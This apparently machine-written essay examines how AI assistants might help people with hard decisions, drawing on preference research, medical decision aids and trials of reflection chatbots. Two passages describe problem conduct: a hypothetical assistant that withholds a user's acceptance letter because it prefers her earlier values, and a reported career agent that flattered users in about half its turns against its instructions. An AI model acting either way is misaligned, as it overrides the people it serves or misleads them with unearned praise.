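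The jam study seems to have had little direct replication. Researchers have tested a related idea much more, that people make better complex decisions if they are distracted and think about the choice unconsciously. In an early study, 60% of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after a distraction, compared with 25% after deliberating. A later experiment with almost 400 people found no such advantage, and *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious* reports several more experiments that didn't find one. These results count against advising Ruth to stop thinking, but they don't refute Wilson and Schooler, who tested the effect of analysing reasons rather than of distraction.

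### Where full reflection might end

A defender of considered wishes could accept all this but reply that hurried gamblers and jam tasters are irrelevant, because what people would want on reflection might be definite even if their present preferences aren't. Philosophers have raised several objections to this reply.

The order in which people consider things may affect what they conclude. Suppose Ruth first thinks about her career and decides that she has been too timid. When she turns to Tom's wish to stay, she sees it as another thing that has held her back. If she had started with Tom, she might have concluded that their life together was the best thing she has, and then seen the job as a threat to it. She could consider the same facts both times, without haste or error, and reach opposite conclusions, because her first thought affects how she interprets the next. She could go back and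 compare the two lines of thought, but the point of view from which she compares them may also depend on which she followed first.

Idealizing Ruth, as Railton idealizes Lonnie, doesn't remove the problem by itself. Suppose Ruth scores moving 8 for her career and 3 for her relationship, and staying 4 and 7. Let w be the weight she gives to her career, and 1 − w the weight for her relationship. Moving is then worth 8w + 3(1 − w), staying is worth 4w + 7(1 − w), and moving is better if w is above 0.5. Better information can correct the scores, and better reasoning can rule out extreme weights. But if neither 0.45 nor 0.55 is ruled out, an idealized Ruth could rationally make either choice. A single answer requires a further claim about which weight is correct, or about how the idealized Ruth should choose one.

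Another difficulty is that some experiences can change the values by which a person judges them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these transformative experiences, and having a first child is one example. Ruth may come to care more about her work if she moves, or more about the life she shares with Tom if she stays, and be glad of her choice either way. Even if she knew exactly how satisfied she would be in each future, she would still have to decide which set of values to judge them by. This also weakens some of the assistant's evidence, because although Ruth was glad she had turned down the transfer, she might have been just as glad if she had accepted it.

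Finally, Ruth's choice may be hard because her options are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par" rather than equal. If they were exactly equal, adding £1,000 a year to one would decide the matter. If the extra money leaves Ruth just as torn, they weren't equal. A sceptic can reply that one option may really be better, and that Ruth's estimates are too rough for £1,000 to make a difference. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang, 2025) follows Chang in denying that hard choices come down to ignorance. On this view, a person who decides between such options makes one of them worth choosing. Choosing is then partly a commitment, and until Ruth makes it, an assistant can't discover which option she ought to prefer, because there is no fact about that yet.

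### Earlier values or newer ones?

Even if Ruth has clear values now, they may not be the ones she had when her assistant got to know her. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. The adviser he imagines keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to become, and gives advice that should bring the first closer to the second. A user who has told it they want to be vegetarian is staying with a family who offer them meat. The adviser reminds them of their aim, and they reply that they don't hold that value. Lang sees three possible explanations:

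- The adviser misunderstood their values from the start.
- Their values have changed.
- They still hold the value but are denying it, because they don't know themselves well or because it is hard to live up to.

An adviser that always keeps to a person's earlier values ("dropping anchor") can't accept a real change of heart, while one that always follows the newest values ("chasing the horizon") will accept any excuse for changing them.

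Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user work out together what has happened, and each owes the other reasons. The adviser might ask what has changed and whether the user ever held the value, since "I never believed that" suggests a faulty model and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change. It might also ask how the user felt when the value came up. Feeling that they betrayed themselves suggests weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old value suggests a real change. The adviser may ask for more explanation the more sudden, important and unexplained the change is. If the evidence stays unclear, it leaves its models as they are and waits.

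Lang admits that an honest change of mind and an excuse can look almost identical. He uses Huckleberry Finn to show how the signs can mislead. Huck feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because he believes it is wrong, so an adviser that treated guilt as proof of weakness would have advised him to turn Jim in. Lang does not test his method on users.

Who bears the burden of proof also matters more when an assistant acts than when it only advises. Lang says the adviser doesn't veto or coerce the user but only refuses to revise its model without good reasons. That is reasonable in a conversation about vegetarianism. But if Ruth says she wants the job and her assistant holds back the acceptance letter because she used to put Tom first, its refusal is a veto. The assistant could instead mention the earlier decision once, ask whether something has changed, and then write the letter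 she asks for.

Co-reasoning fits Ruth better if she is undecided. Neither turning down the transfer nor looking at flats has to reflect her authentic self, and comparing the two may help her decide. Co-reasoning also answers the philosopher Matthieu Queloz's objection that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Lang replies that this is a problem only if the adviser dictates the answer.

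### What prediction can still do

If Ruth has no wish about the job yet, neither asking her a clarifying question nor predicting her answer can identify one. Her answer may still be useful, but the question will have helped produce it.

One reply in defense of prediction is that many wishes are stable. *This outcome feels right!* describes an experiment in which people rated options in one session and let a coin suggest one in a later session. They felt better about the coin's suggestion when it was the option they had rated more highly. The MIT Press Reader article describes studies of imaginary cars in which most people picked the car that best fitted their own ratings of what mattered, whether they deliberated, were distracted or chose at once. Ruth's taste in sign-offs and her dislike of early flights are probably at least as stable. For wishes like these, the idea that people construct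 their preferences when asked gives the assistant little reason to hesitate to predict.

The other reply is that an assistant can predict how a person would reflect even if the person has no stored wish. A constructed preference can be predictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted preference reversals before running their experiments, and designed the bets to produce them. An assistant that knows Ruth's basic values might likewise predict how she would combine them.

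This is a good reply, but the forecast has to specify which process will be used. In Las Vegas, an accurate forecast would have been that many gamblers would pick the P bet if asked to choose but put a higher price on the $ bet if asked to price both. It wouldn't have shown which bet they really wanted.

Suppose an assistant simulates Ruth's deliberation a hundred times, varying the order of the topics, the wording of the questions and how long she thinks. If 95 of the runs end with her declining, the prediction doesn't depend much on how she reflects, and it makes sense to speak of her considered wish. If the runs split evenly, the assistant won't find one by using more computing power. It would also need evidence that the simulated Ruth reflects as the real one does, since the runs could agree because of biases in the language model they share.

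## What has medicine learned from helping patients choose?

Doctors have long faced the same problem as Ruth's assistant. Patients often have to choose between several reasonable treatments, the best choice depends partly on what they care about, and many haven't worked that out yet. Some doctors guess what their patients want. Researchers have run more than 200 randomised trials of an alternative, which is to help patients work it out.

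### How doctors misjudge what patients want

*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) describes two women who have breast surgery they didn't need. Linda has surgery because the hospital mixed up her biopsy results. She never had cancer, and the hospital opens an inquiry as soon as it finds out. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, does have cancer, and she has a mastectomy on her doctor's advice. She then talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy to slow her cancer, expecting to die of something else first. Susan realises that she would have chosen the same. Nobody opens an inquiry, because her doctor never learns that anything went wrong.

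Mulley and colleagues call Susan's case a preference misdiagnosis and report evidence that doctors often misjudge patients' priorities. Doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. They also believed that 96% of those considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59% did. Doctors misjudged patients as a group, but we can't tell from these figures how many individuals had the wrong treatment as a result.

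Many patients were misinformed, so simply asking them what they wanted would not have solved the problem. In one American study, nearly 90% of patients having a non-urgent procedure to widen a heart artery believed it would reduce their risk of a heart attack, although good evidence showed that it wouldn't. When patients with an enlarged prostate learned that surgery could affect their sex lives, 40% fewer wanted it. In a British trial, 48% of women with abnormal menstrual bleeding had surgery after usual care, compared with 38% of those who received a decision aid and an interview about their preferences.

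The remedy that Mulley and colleagues propose starts with a prediction. The doctor sets aside what they would choose for themselves, uses data on similar patients to estimate what this patient would want if fully informed, and then tests the estimate in conversation. The data hardly existed in 2012, and Mulley and colleagues insist that no doctor should treat a patient as the average one. They also think that a patient who asks for a recommendation should get one. (Mulley received fees and royalties from organisations that produce or distribute decision aids.)

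### Team talk, option talk and decision talk

In shared decision making, clinicians and patients decide together, using good information about the options and what matters to the patient. Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, divide the conversation into three stages:

1. In team talk, the clinician explains that there is a choice to make, offers support and asks about the patient's goals.
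2. In option talk, they compare the options and discuss the harms and benefits of each.
3. In decision talk, the clinician asks what matters most to the patient, and they reach a decision that reflects the patient's informed preferences.

The conversation can move back and forth between the stages or continue over several visits. Team talk comes first partly because patients who hear that they have a choice may fear the doctor is leaving them to make it alone. The model also allows for people who want to understand their options without taking full responsibility for the decision. Ruth might be one of them when she types "just pick one" about her treatment.

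Elwyn and colleagues developed the model by consulting experts and surveying doctors, 59% of whom agreed that it could help in practice. They did not test whether patients decide better with it.

Clinicians sometimes spend little time on a stage. *How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?* analysed meetings where cancer specialists discussed a case with the patient present. Option talk made up 78% of the remarks, decision talk 17% and team talk 5%. The specialists usually listed only one or two options.

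### A decision aid for prostate cancer

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that supports this conversation. It states the decision, sets out the options with their benefits and harms, and helps patients clarify their values. For a man who has just learned that he has prostate cancer that hasn't spread, an aid would first make clear that he has a choice between surgery, radiotherapy and active surveillance. Active surveillance means having regular tests and starting treatment only if the cancer progresses.

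The next step is to explain the options and their risks. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, reports that in a large British trial, 98 out of 100 patients offered surveillance had not died of prostate cancer after ten years, compared with 99 out of 100 of those offered either surgery or radiotherapy. These absolute risks are much less alarming than relative ones. A leaflet could say that surgery halves the risk of dying from the cancer, from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, but NICE concludes that the evidence shows no difference in deaths.

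Spohn and Grosu report in *Fifteen-year outcomes after monitoring, surgery, or radiotherapy for prostate cancer* that deaths were still similar across the options after 15 years, but that the cancer spread significantly less often in men who had surgery or radiotherapy. Surveillance may let a man delay or avoid the side effects of those treatments, which can include loss of sexual function. His choice therefore depends on how much he minds each of these risks.

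The values exercise helps him work this out. NICE suggests four questions: what he wants from treatment, which risks worry him most, how treatment would affect his daily life, and what would happen without it. Prostate Scotland's *DECISION MAKING* booklet has a chart where he can record what matters most to him and how he feels about each treatment. He takes the chart to his appointment so the clinician can explain anything he is still unsure about.

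Some decision aids tailor the information to the patient. *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer* describes a German website that patients can use only with a card on which their urologist has written the main test results. The patient adds information about himself, and the website adapts its videos to his life expectancy, his erectile function and the risk from his cancer. He makes the final decision with his urologist.

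Researchers and clinicians have also agreed on standards for these tools. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) cover matters such as reviewing the evidence, presenting probabilities, writing for people with limited health literacy and dealing with conflicts of interest. According to *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* (Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, 2013), developers should also show under IPDAS that an aid improves both the process of deciding and the decision itself. A decision is good in this sense if an informed patient gets the treatment that fits their goals.

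Sepucha and colleagues argue against judging decisions by how patients' health turns out. If a patient accepts a small risk for a large benefit and then suffers a serious complication, the complication doesn't make the choice a bad one.

### What 209 trials found

The latest review of decision aids from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024). It combined 209 randomised trials covering 71 decisions and 107,698 participants. The trials compared aids with usual care, which could mean general information, a leaflet on another topic or nothing.

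| Outcome | Result with a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Making an informed choice that matches one's values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Having an accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower out of 100 | 58 |
| Feeling unclear about one's values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 | 55 |
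| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
| Regret | no difference | 22 |
| Length of consultation, aid used beforehand | no difference | 5 |
| Length of consultation, aid used during it | 1.5 minutes longer | 8 |

The first result means that if 40 in 100 patients made an informed choice that matched their values under usual care, about 70 would with an aid. The 95% confidence interval is 1.44 to 2.13, which corresponds to 58 to 85 patients. Stacey and colleagues have only moderate confidence in this result because few of the trials measured it. They have high confidence in the results for knowledge, risk, feeling informed, clarity about values, passivity and regret.

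The gain in knowledge is expected, since some of the comparison groups received no information. The results for passivity and time are more useful to anyone worried about burdening people. The aids led more patients to take part in the decision, which is well worth an extra minute and a half.

Surprisingly, better-informed patients regretted their choices no less than others. They may not have chosen any better, or people may come to terms with whatever they choose. Some trials may have measured regret too early, since in one trial a values exercise reduced regret only after a year.

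### Do values exercises help?

The Cochrane results are for whole decision aids, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the values exercise. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed trials that tested the exercises separately. It included only explicit exercises, in which people do something such as fill in a worksheet, move sliders or have a structured conversation. The comparison groups had no exercise or only an implicit one, such as encouragement to think about what matters.

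The review covers 43 exercises. In some, people divide a budget of points between features of the options or pick the best and worst items from a series of lists. In others, they say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a condition. In the 11 trials that reported whether choices matched people's stated values, the exercises reduced mismatches by 4 percentage points. They also reduced decisional conflict, a measure of how unsure people feel about a choice, including whether they feel uninformed, unclear about their values or unsupported, by 0.20 standard deviations (a small effect).

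Four percentage points is much less than you might expect from the Cochrane figure. The two reviews measure slightly different outcomes, because Cochrane's also requires the patient to be informed. Much of the benefit of decision aids may therefore come from the information in them.

### Multicriteria decision analysis

Multicriteria decision analysis led people to make choices that matched their values more often than the other exercises did. The patient rates how much each feature of the options matters. A formula then combines these ratings with scores for how well each option does on each feature, and shows the patient which option fits best.

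Suppose Ruth uses the exercise to choose between her two treatments, the operation and the year of tablets. She rates the importance of three features out of 10, and its designers have scored each treatment from 0 to 10.

| | Importance to Ruth | Operation | Tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having energy day to day | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Avoiding surgery | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Missing little work | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Her ratings add up to 10, so the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

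- operation: 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4
- tablets: 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.1

The tablets fit her ratings better. She can also see how changing a rating would affect the result. If she thinks about what a year of tiredness would be like and raises her rating for energy from 5 to 9, the operation moves ahead, 5.4 to 5.2.

The result depends just as much on which features the designers included. Suppose Ruth also wants to finish her treatment quickly, and would rate speed 5. If the operation scores 9 on speed and the tablets score 1, the operation wins by 5.9 to 4.4. But if speed isn't on the list, the tablets will score higher, and Ruth may never notice that speed was left out. Witteman and colleagues warn that people often can't add their own features to these exercises, and recommend research into which features matter to patients.

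An open conversation would avoid this problem, and some researchers prefer an unhurried talk with a clinician for decisions with many different features. But trials of open discussion had weak results. In one, people with advanced cancer communicated better about their future care but became more distressed.

### Do the choices really match people's values?

The advantage of multicriteria decision analysis may come partly from how researchers measure whether a choice matches a person's values. They ask what matters to the person, record the choice, and calculate how well the two fit. If Ruth has just seen a score of 6.1 for tablets and 4.4 for the operation, she can pass this test by choosing the higher-scoring option. Witteman and colleagues make the same point about their own finding.

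They add that studies of imaginary decisions heavily influenced their main results. Witteman and others ran a large set of experiments in which adults imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations. Decision analysis brought their choices closer to their values. When some of the same researchers tested the method on 407 parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child against flu, it made no difference to how well the parents' choices matched their values.

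A bigger problem is that the exercise may change the values that researchers use to judge the choice. Suppose an aid tells a man about survival, sexual function and incontinence, and asks him to rate each. He may then care more about incontinence than before, and his choice will probably reflect that. Men who had usual care haven't rated anything, so their answers to the same questions may be less settled and fit their choices less well. Researchers would then find an improvement even if the aid had only made people more consistent with its own list. If people construct their preferences during the exercise, measuring the man's values earlier can't solve this, because he may not have had any on these matters.

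Researchers could check whether people give the same answers later. In a survey of 352 breast cancer survivors, *Measuring decision quality* (Lee, Wetschler and colleagues, 2014) found only moderate agreement when people reported their treatment goals twice, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.78, where 1 would mean identical answers. The survivors had already been treated, so they may also have adjusted their goals to fit their treatment. A stricter test would be to give similar patients two equally good decision aids that list the features differently, and see whether they make the same choices.

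In *Are We Improving?*, Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues (2021) found that only 12 of 49 trials measured whether patients' choices matched their values. Of the 12 measures those trials used, only one came with any evidence of reliability, and only one with any evidence of validity. Sepucha and colleagues found that some earlier trials counted a choice as informed and values-based if patients knew the facts, felt clear about their values and had a firm intention. A patient could meet all three conditions and still choose a treatment that conflicted with what they said mattered to them.

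Blinding is another weakness, though it's hard to say how serious. In 161 of the 209 Cochrane trials, the reports didn't make clear whether participants and staff knew who had the aid. Participants who spend half an hour on a values exercise usually know they have had the aid, and may say they feel clearer because they expect to. This could inflate the results for feeling informed or clear about values, but it is less likely to explain the gain in knowledge, which the trials measured with factual questions.

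### Why clinicians rarely use decision aids

More than 90 clinical guidelines refer to the Cochrane review, according to Cochrane's *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), but decision aids are still hard to get into ordinary practice. For *Clinician Needs and Requirements for a Decision Aid Navigator*, Morse, Reale and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 American clinicians who had used decision aids. The clinicians complained that they lacked time, had to leave the patient's electronic record to open an aid, and had to type in data by hand. They also wanted to know who had checked an aid before they relied on it, because the evidence changes quickly. All 13 worked at academic medical centres, so clinicians elsewhere may find aids even harder to use.

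Elwyn and colleagues think clinicians' attitudes are a bigger obstacle than these practical problems. *Shared decision-making with patients with limited health literacy* found that family doctors sometimes took a patient's passivity as a reason to decide for them. But a patient may be passive because they haven't understood the options or don't know they are allowed a say.

### Decision aids that use language models

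A language model could do some of this work, such as explaining the options in plain words, answering follow-up questions and filling in forms from a patient's record. So far, researchers have mostly tested whether models give good answers. In *Evaluating an AI Chatbot “Prostate Cancer Info”*, Owens and Leonard (2025) asked a customised version of ChatGPT 23 common questions about prostate cancer screening and rated its replies for accuracy, completeness and readability. They didn't study what men decided after reading the replies. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on health communication, counted 33 studies of models that answer patients' questions but only five on shared decision making.

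*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (2026) describes a tool that uses young patients' preferences and clinical data to propose up to two drug treatment plans. Specialists and another language model evaluated the plans, and patients tried the tool, but this feasibility study did not test whether patients chose better. The design is closer to prediction than to a traditional decision aid, and a patient who sees two finished plans has less reason to ask about a third option.

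There is a little randomised evidence on chatbots more generally. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* (2026) compared a chatbot for people considering genetic tests for cancer risk with enhanced usual care. Average decisional conflict was 33 out of 100 with the chatbot and 53 without it, and average regret was 17.5 with it and 37 without. The differences are large, but the trial was too small to establish them, and the researchers plan a bigger one.

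### What an assistant could borrow

AI assistants could balance options the way decision aids do. A good aid describes each option in similar detail, covers outcomes over the same period and includes the option of waiting. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) warns that a chatbot's answer can be accurate and still steer a patient, by framing the options unevenly or leaving one out. If Ruth's assistant writes three paragraphs about the new job and one line about staying, the comparison may be unfair even if every sentence is true.

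They could also use short, explicit exercises instead of hoping that users' values will emerge in conversation. VOICE, a tool for older people with advanced cancer, covers seven values, including living longer, staying independent and keeping medical expenses manageable. *Advancing Knowledge of Values-Clarification Processes During Complex Decision-Making Among Older Adults* explains that users answer seven questions about which values matter most and least to them, usually in eight minutes or less, then receive a summary with questions to ask their oncologist. Researchers have yet to show that VOICE improves decisions, but its format suits an assistant. Ruth could compare a few things she cares about and come away with questions for Tom and the employer, without being given a score that picks an option for her.

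Developers could also follow IPDAS's example and publish standards for this kind of help. These could cover where an assistant gets its facts, how it presents probabilities, and whether its maker earns money from any of the options. The Cochrane trials suggest testing what users understand after talking to an assistant, not only whether they felt helped.

### What doesn't carry over

People who develop a decision aid for prostate cancer know the main treatments in advance and can ask hundreds of patients what worried them. Thousands more can then use the aid. Nobody will do this work for Ruth's job offer, so her assistant has to list the options and their features itself in a few seconds. One missing feature can reverse the answer, as it did with her treatment.

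The assistant also has much weaker evidence than NICE. NICE can report how many men out of 100 survive because researchers followed men in a large trial for years. No trial has randomly assigned people like Ruth to move or stay. If the assistant told her that 70 couples out of 100 are happy after such a move, the figure would look like NICE's, but no comparable study would support it. The assistant would do better to tell her which facts it has checked and which are guesses.

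Finally, medical decision aids are designed for patients who have a clinician responsible for them. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* describes the aids as a supplement to the consultation. The urologist enters the test results, can notice if a patient misunderstands them, and is accountable for the treatment. Patients seem to value this. In *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information*, Carl, Haggenmüller and colleagues found that urology patients preferred language models to search engines for information but wanted medical advice from a human urologist. When Ruth is choosing a treatment, her assistant can send her back to her doctor. When she is deciding about the job offer, nobody has that role, and Tom, who knows her best, has a stake in her decision.

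## Do assistants that prompt reflection help people decide?

Ruth has no decision aid for her job offer, but a reflection assistant can start from what she has said and ask about what she has left out or barely explained. Researchers have tested several of these assistants. Most of the studies measure what people say or feel during the conversation, and only a few compare the assistant with something simpler, such as a written form.

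### How Reflecti-Mate chooses a question

People often focus on some parts of a big decision and neglect others. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran et al., 2026) gives the example of a job offer that requires moving. One person keeps thinking about how exciting it would be and never looks into the practicalities. Another works through the salary and living costs but hardly considers being far from family. The paper's agent, also called Reflecti-Mate, looks for gaps like these and asks about them without giving advice.

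The user first writes down their thoughts without help. A language model then splits the text into thoughts and sorts most of them into three kinds: internal (feelings and values), external (facts, constraints and other people) and experiential (what has happened to the user or others before). It also attaches each detail to the thought it supports. For each kind, the agent then calculates coverage, which is the number of thoughts plus the number of supporting details, and average depth, which is coverage divided by the number of thoughts. A thought with no details therefore has a depth of 1.

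Suppose Ruth writes that the salary is better, rents are higher in the other city and Tom would have to find new work, and she supports these points with four details in all. She also writes that she dreads Mondays and feels guilty about Tom, but doesn't explain either feeling.

| | Thoughts | Supporting details | Coverage | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Internal | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
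| Experiential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can explore or deepen. To explore, it picks the kind of thought Ruth has covered least and asks a scripted question about it, in this case what lessons from her past might help. Ruth might then remember the transfer she turned down two years ago. To deepen, it picks a thought with little detail, and the language model writes a follow-up question, such as what makes her feel guilty about Tom. The agent chooses between exploring and deepening at random, with a set probability for each, and updates its figures after every answer. If Ruth had little to say about a thought, the agent becomes less likely to return to it.

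Tarvirdians and colleagues tried this with 128 people facing a big decision, such as whether to buy a home or end a relationship. Half used Reflecti-Mate. The others used the same language model, prompted to broaden and deepen the user's thinking but without the running tally. Among Reflecti-Mate's users, 72% agreed that its questions helped them bring together "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of the others. The groups didn't differ significantly on whether the questions helped them elaborate (72% and 79%).

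The researchers also used software that counts types of words. People who talked to the simpler agent shifted towards analytical language, even if they had begun by writing mainly about feelings, whereas Reflecti-Mate's users kept a more even mix. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the software counts emotion words and past-tense verbs, and Reflecti-Mate asks directly about emotions and past experiences. Its users would probably have used more of these words whether or not the questions helped them.

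The study didn't require anyone to make a decision, so it can't show whether people decided better. Ten participants across both groups complained that the agent only asked questions or said they had also expected advice.

### Asking why something is missing

If Ruth writes almost entirely about Tom, she may be avoiding the subject of money, or she may have concluded that Tom matters most. Reflecti-Mate would steer her to another subject in either case. In *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) changed the agent so that it pauses when it would normally switch subject. It describes the pattern it sees to the user, without revealing which subject it would have chosen, then asks whether they recognise the pattern, why it might be there and what they would like to explore next.

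In 232 of these pauses with 62 people, users recognised the pattern 89% of the time. Their explanations fell into nine groups. Most commonly, in 28% of cases, users said they had deliberately concentrated on one side of the decision because it mattered most. In 20% they described a personal habit, such as rationalising bad feelings instead of facing them, and in 14% they named an emotion, such as guilt. In one set of 19 pauses that looked alike to the agent, users gave eight of the nine kinds of explanation.

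Users picked the direction the agent would have taken in only 45% of the pauses. When they continued the conversation, 74% of their choices moved away from the kind of thought they had covered most. Tarvirdians and colleagues take this as a sign that people broaden their thinking once they see the pattern. But if users could always choose from all three kinds of thought, random choices would move away from the most covered one 67% of the time, so the effect may be small.

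The explanations may also be rationalisations, like those of the shoppers who explained why they preferred a jam they hadn't chosen. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether asking led to better decisions. It does give a good reason not to assume that someone has overlooked something just because they didn't mention it.

### Asking or advising

Some people want advice, and an assistant can combine it with questions. In *Thinking Assistants* (2023, later revised), Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni compared four ways of helping 80 people consider whether professional success or work-life balance was more important for their next five years. One group wrote in a text box on their own. Another talked to a chatbot that only asked questions, and a third to one that only gave advice. The fourth group's chatbot offered some guidance and then asked a question based on it, such as what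 in their life was not negotiable.

Two raters who didn't know which group was which counted the reasons and strategies in each conversation. The group that received both guidance and questions produced significantly more than any other group. Questions alone did no better than the text box, and some people found them hard to answer or unproductive. In the advice group, 8 of 20 said the messages were too long or gave too much information.

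Participants didn't notice this difference, as the four groups gave similar ratings for how deeply they had thought and how much insight they had gained. The raters' count is also an imperfect measure, because the jam study suggested that listing more reasons doesn't lead to a better decision.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared advice with feedback on the user's own reasoning. In the study, 21 people, most of them experienced investors, managed a simulated portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. Each person used two assistants, in random order. RecommendAI recommended which funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI first asked them to write down what they planned to do and why, then returned their text with comments added, such as a warning that two of their funds overlapped.

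| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Found the assistant helpful | 17 of 21 people | 15 of 21 |
| Said it gave them new insights | 11 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Confident in their decision beforehand | 14 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Satisfied once they saw the result | 14 of 21 | 9 of 21 |

People were more confident after receiving a recommendation from RecommendAI, but more satisfied with how their decisions turned out after using ExtendAI. Which assistant looks better therefore depends on whether a researcher measures confidence or satisfaction. The study is too small to be conclusive, and Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests. Satisfaction also depended on how the study's invented market moved.

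With RecommendAI, 45% of the trades people made were ones it had suggested. With ExtendAI, 23% of trades differed from the person's written plan. These figures measure different things, since people might have made some of the recommended trades anyway. Still, a companion paper, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), points out that ExtendAI's comments can come too late, after people have settled on a plan. If Ruth has to write out her case for declining before the assistant responds, she may have already convinced herself by the time it does.

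### Reflection that teaches the assistant

An assistant could also use a reflective conversation to predict the user's later judgments. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* tested this with 21 people who each explained what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They watched a simulated farm worker pick apples on a grid divided into four orchards, and commented on a few examples. A language model then suggested features they might be judging by, such as whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, and others they might consider. They could accept or reject these and revise their definition. The system then prompted them about the example it could classify with the least confidence.

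The whole conversation then served as that person's reward model, which scores an AI agent's behaviour as good or bad. The language model was given the conversation and a new example, and predicted whether this person would call the behaviour respectful. Its balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%, was 68%, compared with 59% for a version that received people's comments without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in accidents where harm to someone was unavoidable. Balanced accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it.

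The advantage may come partly from changing people's minds. Participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue, and several said that the system's guesses and suggestions had altered their definition of respect. The version without the dialogue was therefore tested against views that, for some people, the dialogue had changed. The method may be better at predicting what people think after it has talked to them, which is useful but doesn't show that it uncovered what they thought before.

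An ordinary classifier trained on 30 of a person's own labels scored 59% on respect and 79% on the car accidents, where the reflective model scored 65%. But the reflective model needed only four to six examples. When people disagree widely and won't label dozens of cases, a short conversation may be the better way to learn a standard that an assistant will apply repeatedly. That conversation would be less useful for Ruth's decision, which she will make only once.

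### A career agent against a written form

Unlike these studies, a randomised trial by Serena Soh and colleagues followed people for long enough to see where the reflection led. It ran twice in 2025, first with 165 students and then with a national sample of 277 Americans, mostly in their twenties, of whom 224 completed the trial. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) describe the trial and analyse its conversations in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, which they released in September 2026, ahead of a 2027 conference.

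The programme asked people to reflect on their careers on four consecutive days:

1. They chose the career goal that best fitted their interests, values and skills.
2. They picked one obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it.
3. They turned the strategy into three steps with dates.
4. They imagined their future self and the people who could support them.

Half the participants did this in conversation with an agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The other half answered nearly identical questions in an online form, which accepted whatever they typed. In the national sample, participants in both groups wrote about 1,400 words each. Everyone completed questionnaires before and after the programme and again a month later.

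Daily surveys suggested the programme helped in both formats. In the national sample, however, people who talked to the agent ended up slightly less settled than those who used the form. The table gives the differences as standardised coefficients (β), where 0.1 is conventionally small.

| | Agent compared with form (β) |
|---|---|
| Exploring their chosen direction in depth | −0.08 |
| Identifying with their commitment | −0.07 |
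| Making a commitment (two questionnaires) | −0.07 and −0.05 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning in life | −0.08 |
| Doubt about their career | +0.04 |
| Flexibility about their career | +0.06 |
| Exploring a range of careers, one month later | +0.13 |

These differences are tiny, and an effect of 0.04 is too small to notice in a person. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant among the students, and the researchers had not registered career doubt as an outcome in advance. But earlier studies of reflection chatbots, most of which had no comparison group, suggested that the agent would do better. A form also costs much less to run, so even equal results would be a poor outcome for the agent.

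### What the agent did

To find out what might explain the result, Nepal and colleagues recorded whether the agent asked an open question, gave praise, raised a doubt, or pressed the person to settle on something in each of the 17,930 turns of the conversations, including those from the student sample. Two people labeled a sample of the turns by hand. The researchers checked language models against these human labels, then used the models to label the rest.

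In the national sample, the agent was instructed to keep its replies to one or two sentences, and 72% of them were that short. It was also instructed not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions, but it praised the participant in 51.7% of its turns and challenged them in 1.2%. More than half of the participants were never challenged during the four days. The students' agent had no instruction to challenge anyone and did so in 1.1% of its turns, so the instruction seems to have made no difference. The human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, but challenges would be rare under any reasonable definition.

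The agent praised people in about half of its turns, whether they were exploring an idea, describing a bad day or typing a few words to get through the exercise. That count includes short openers such as "Great". Without them, the agent still praised people in about a third of its turns. Surprisingly, people who received a lot of praise fared no worse on any outcome than those who received less. We can't tell from the study how people would have fared with no praise.

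The agent also asked each person about ten times over the four days to choose one goal, obstacle or step. People answered 175 of these requests without making a decision, and the agent almost always asked again. In one exchange, the agent asked whether seeking advice or applying widely would work better, and the participant wanted to do both. The agent approved, then asked which one felt right as a next step. The participant guessed they would seek advice, maybe next week.

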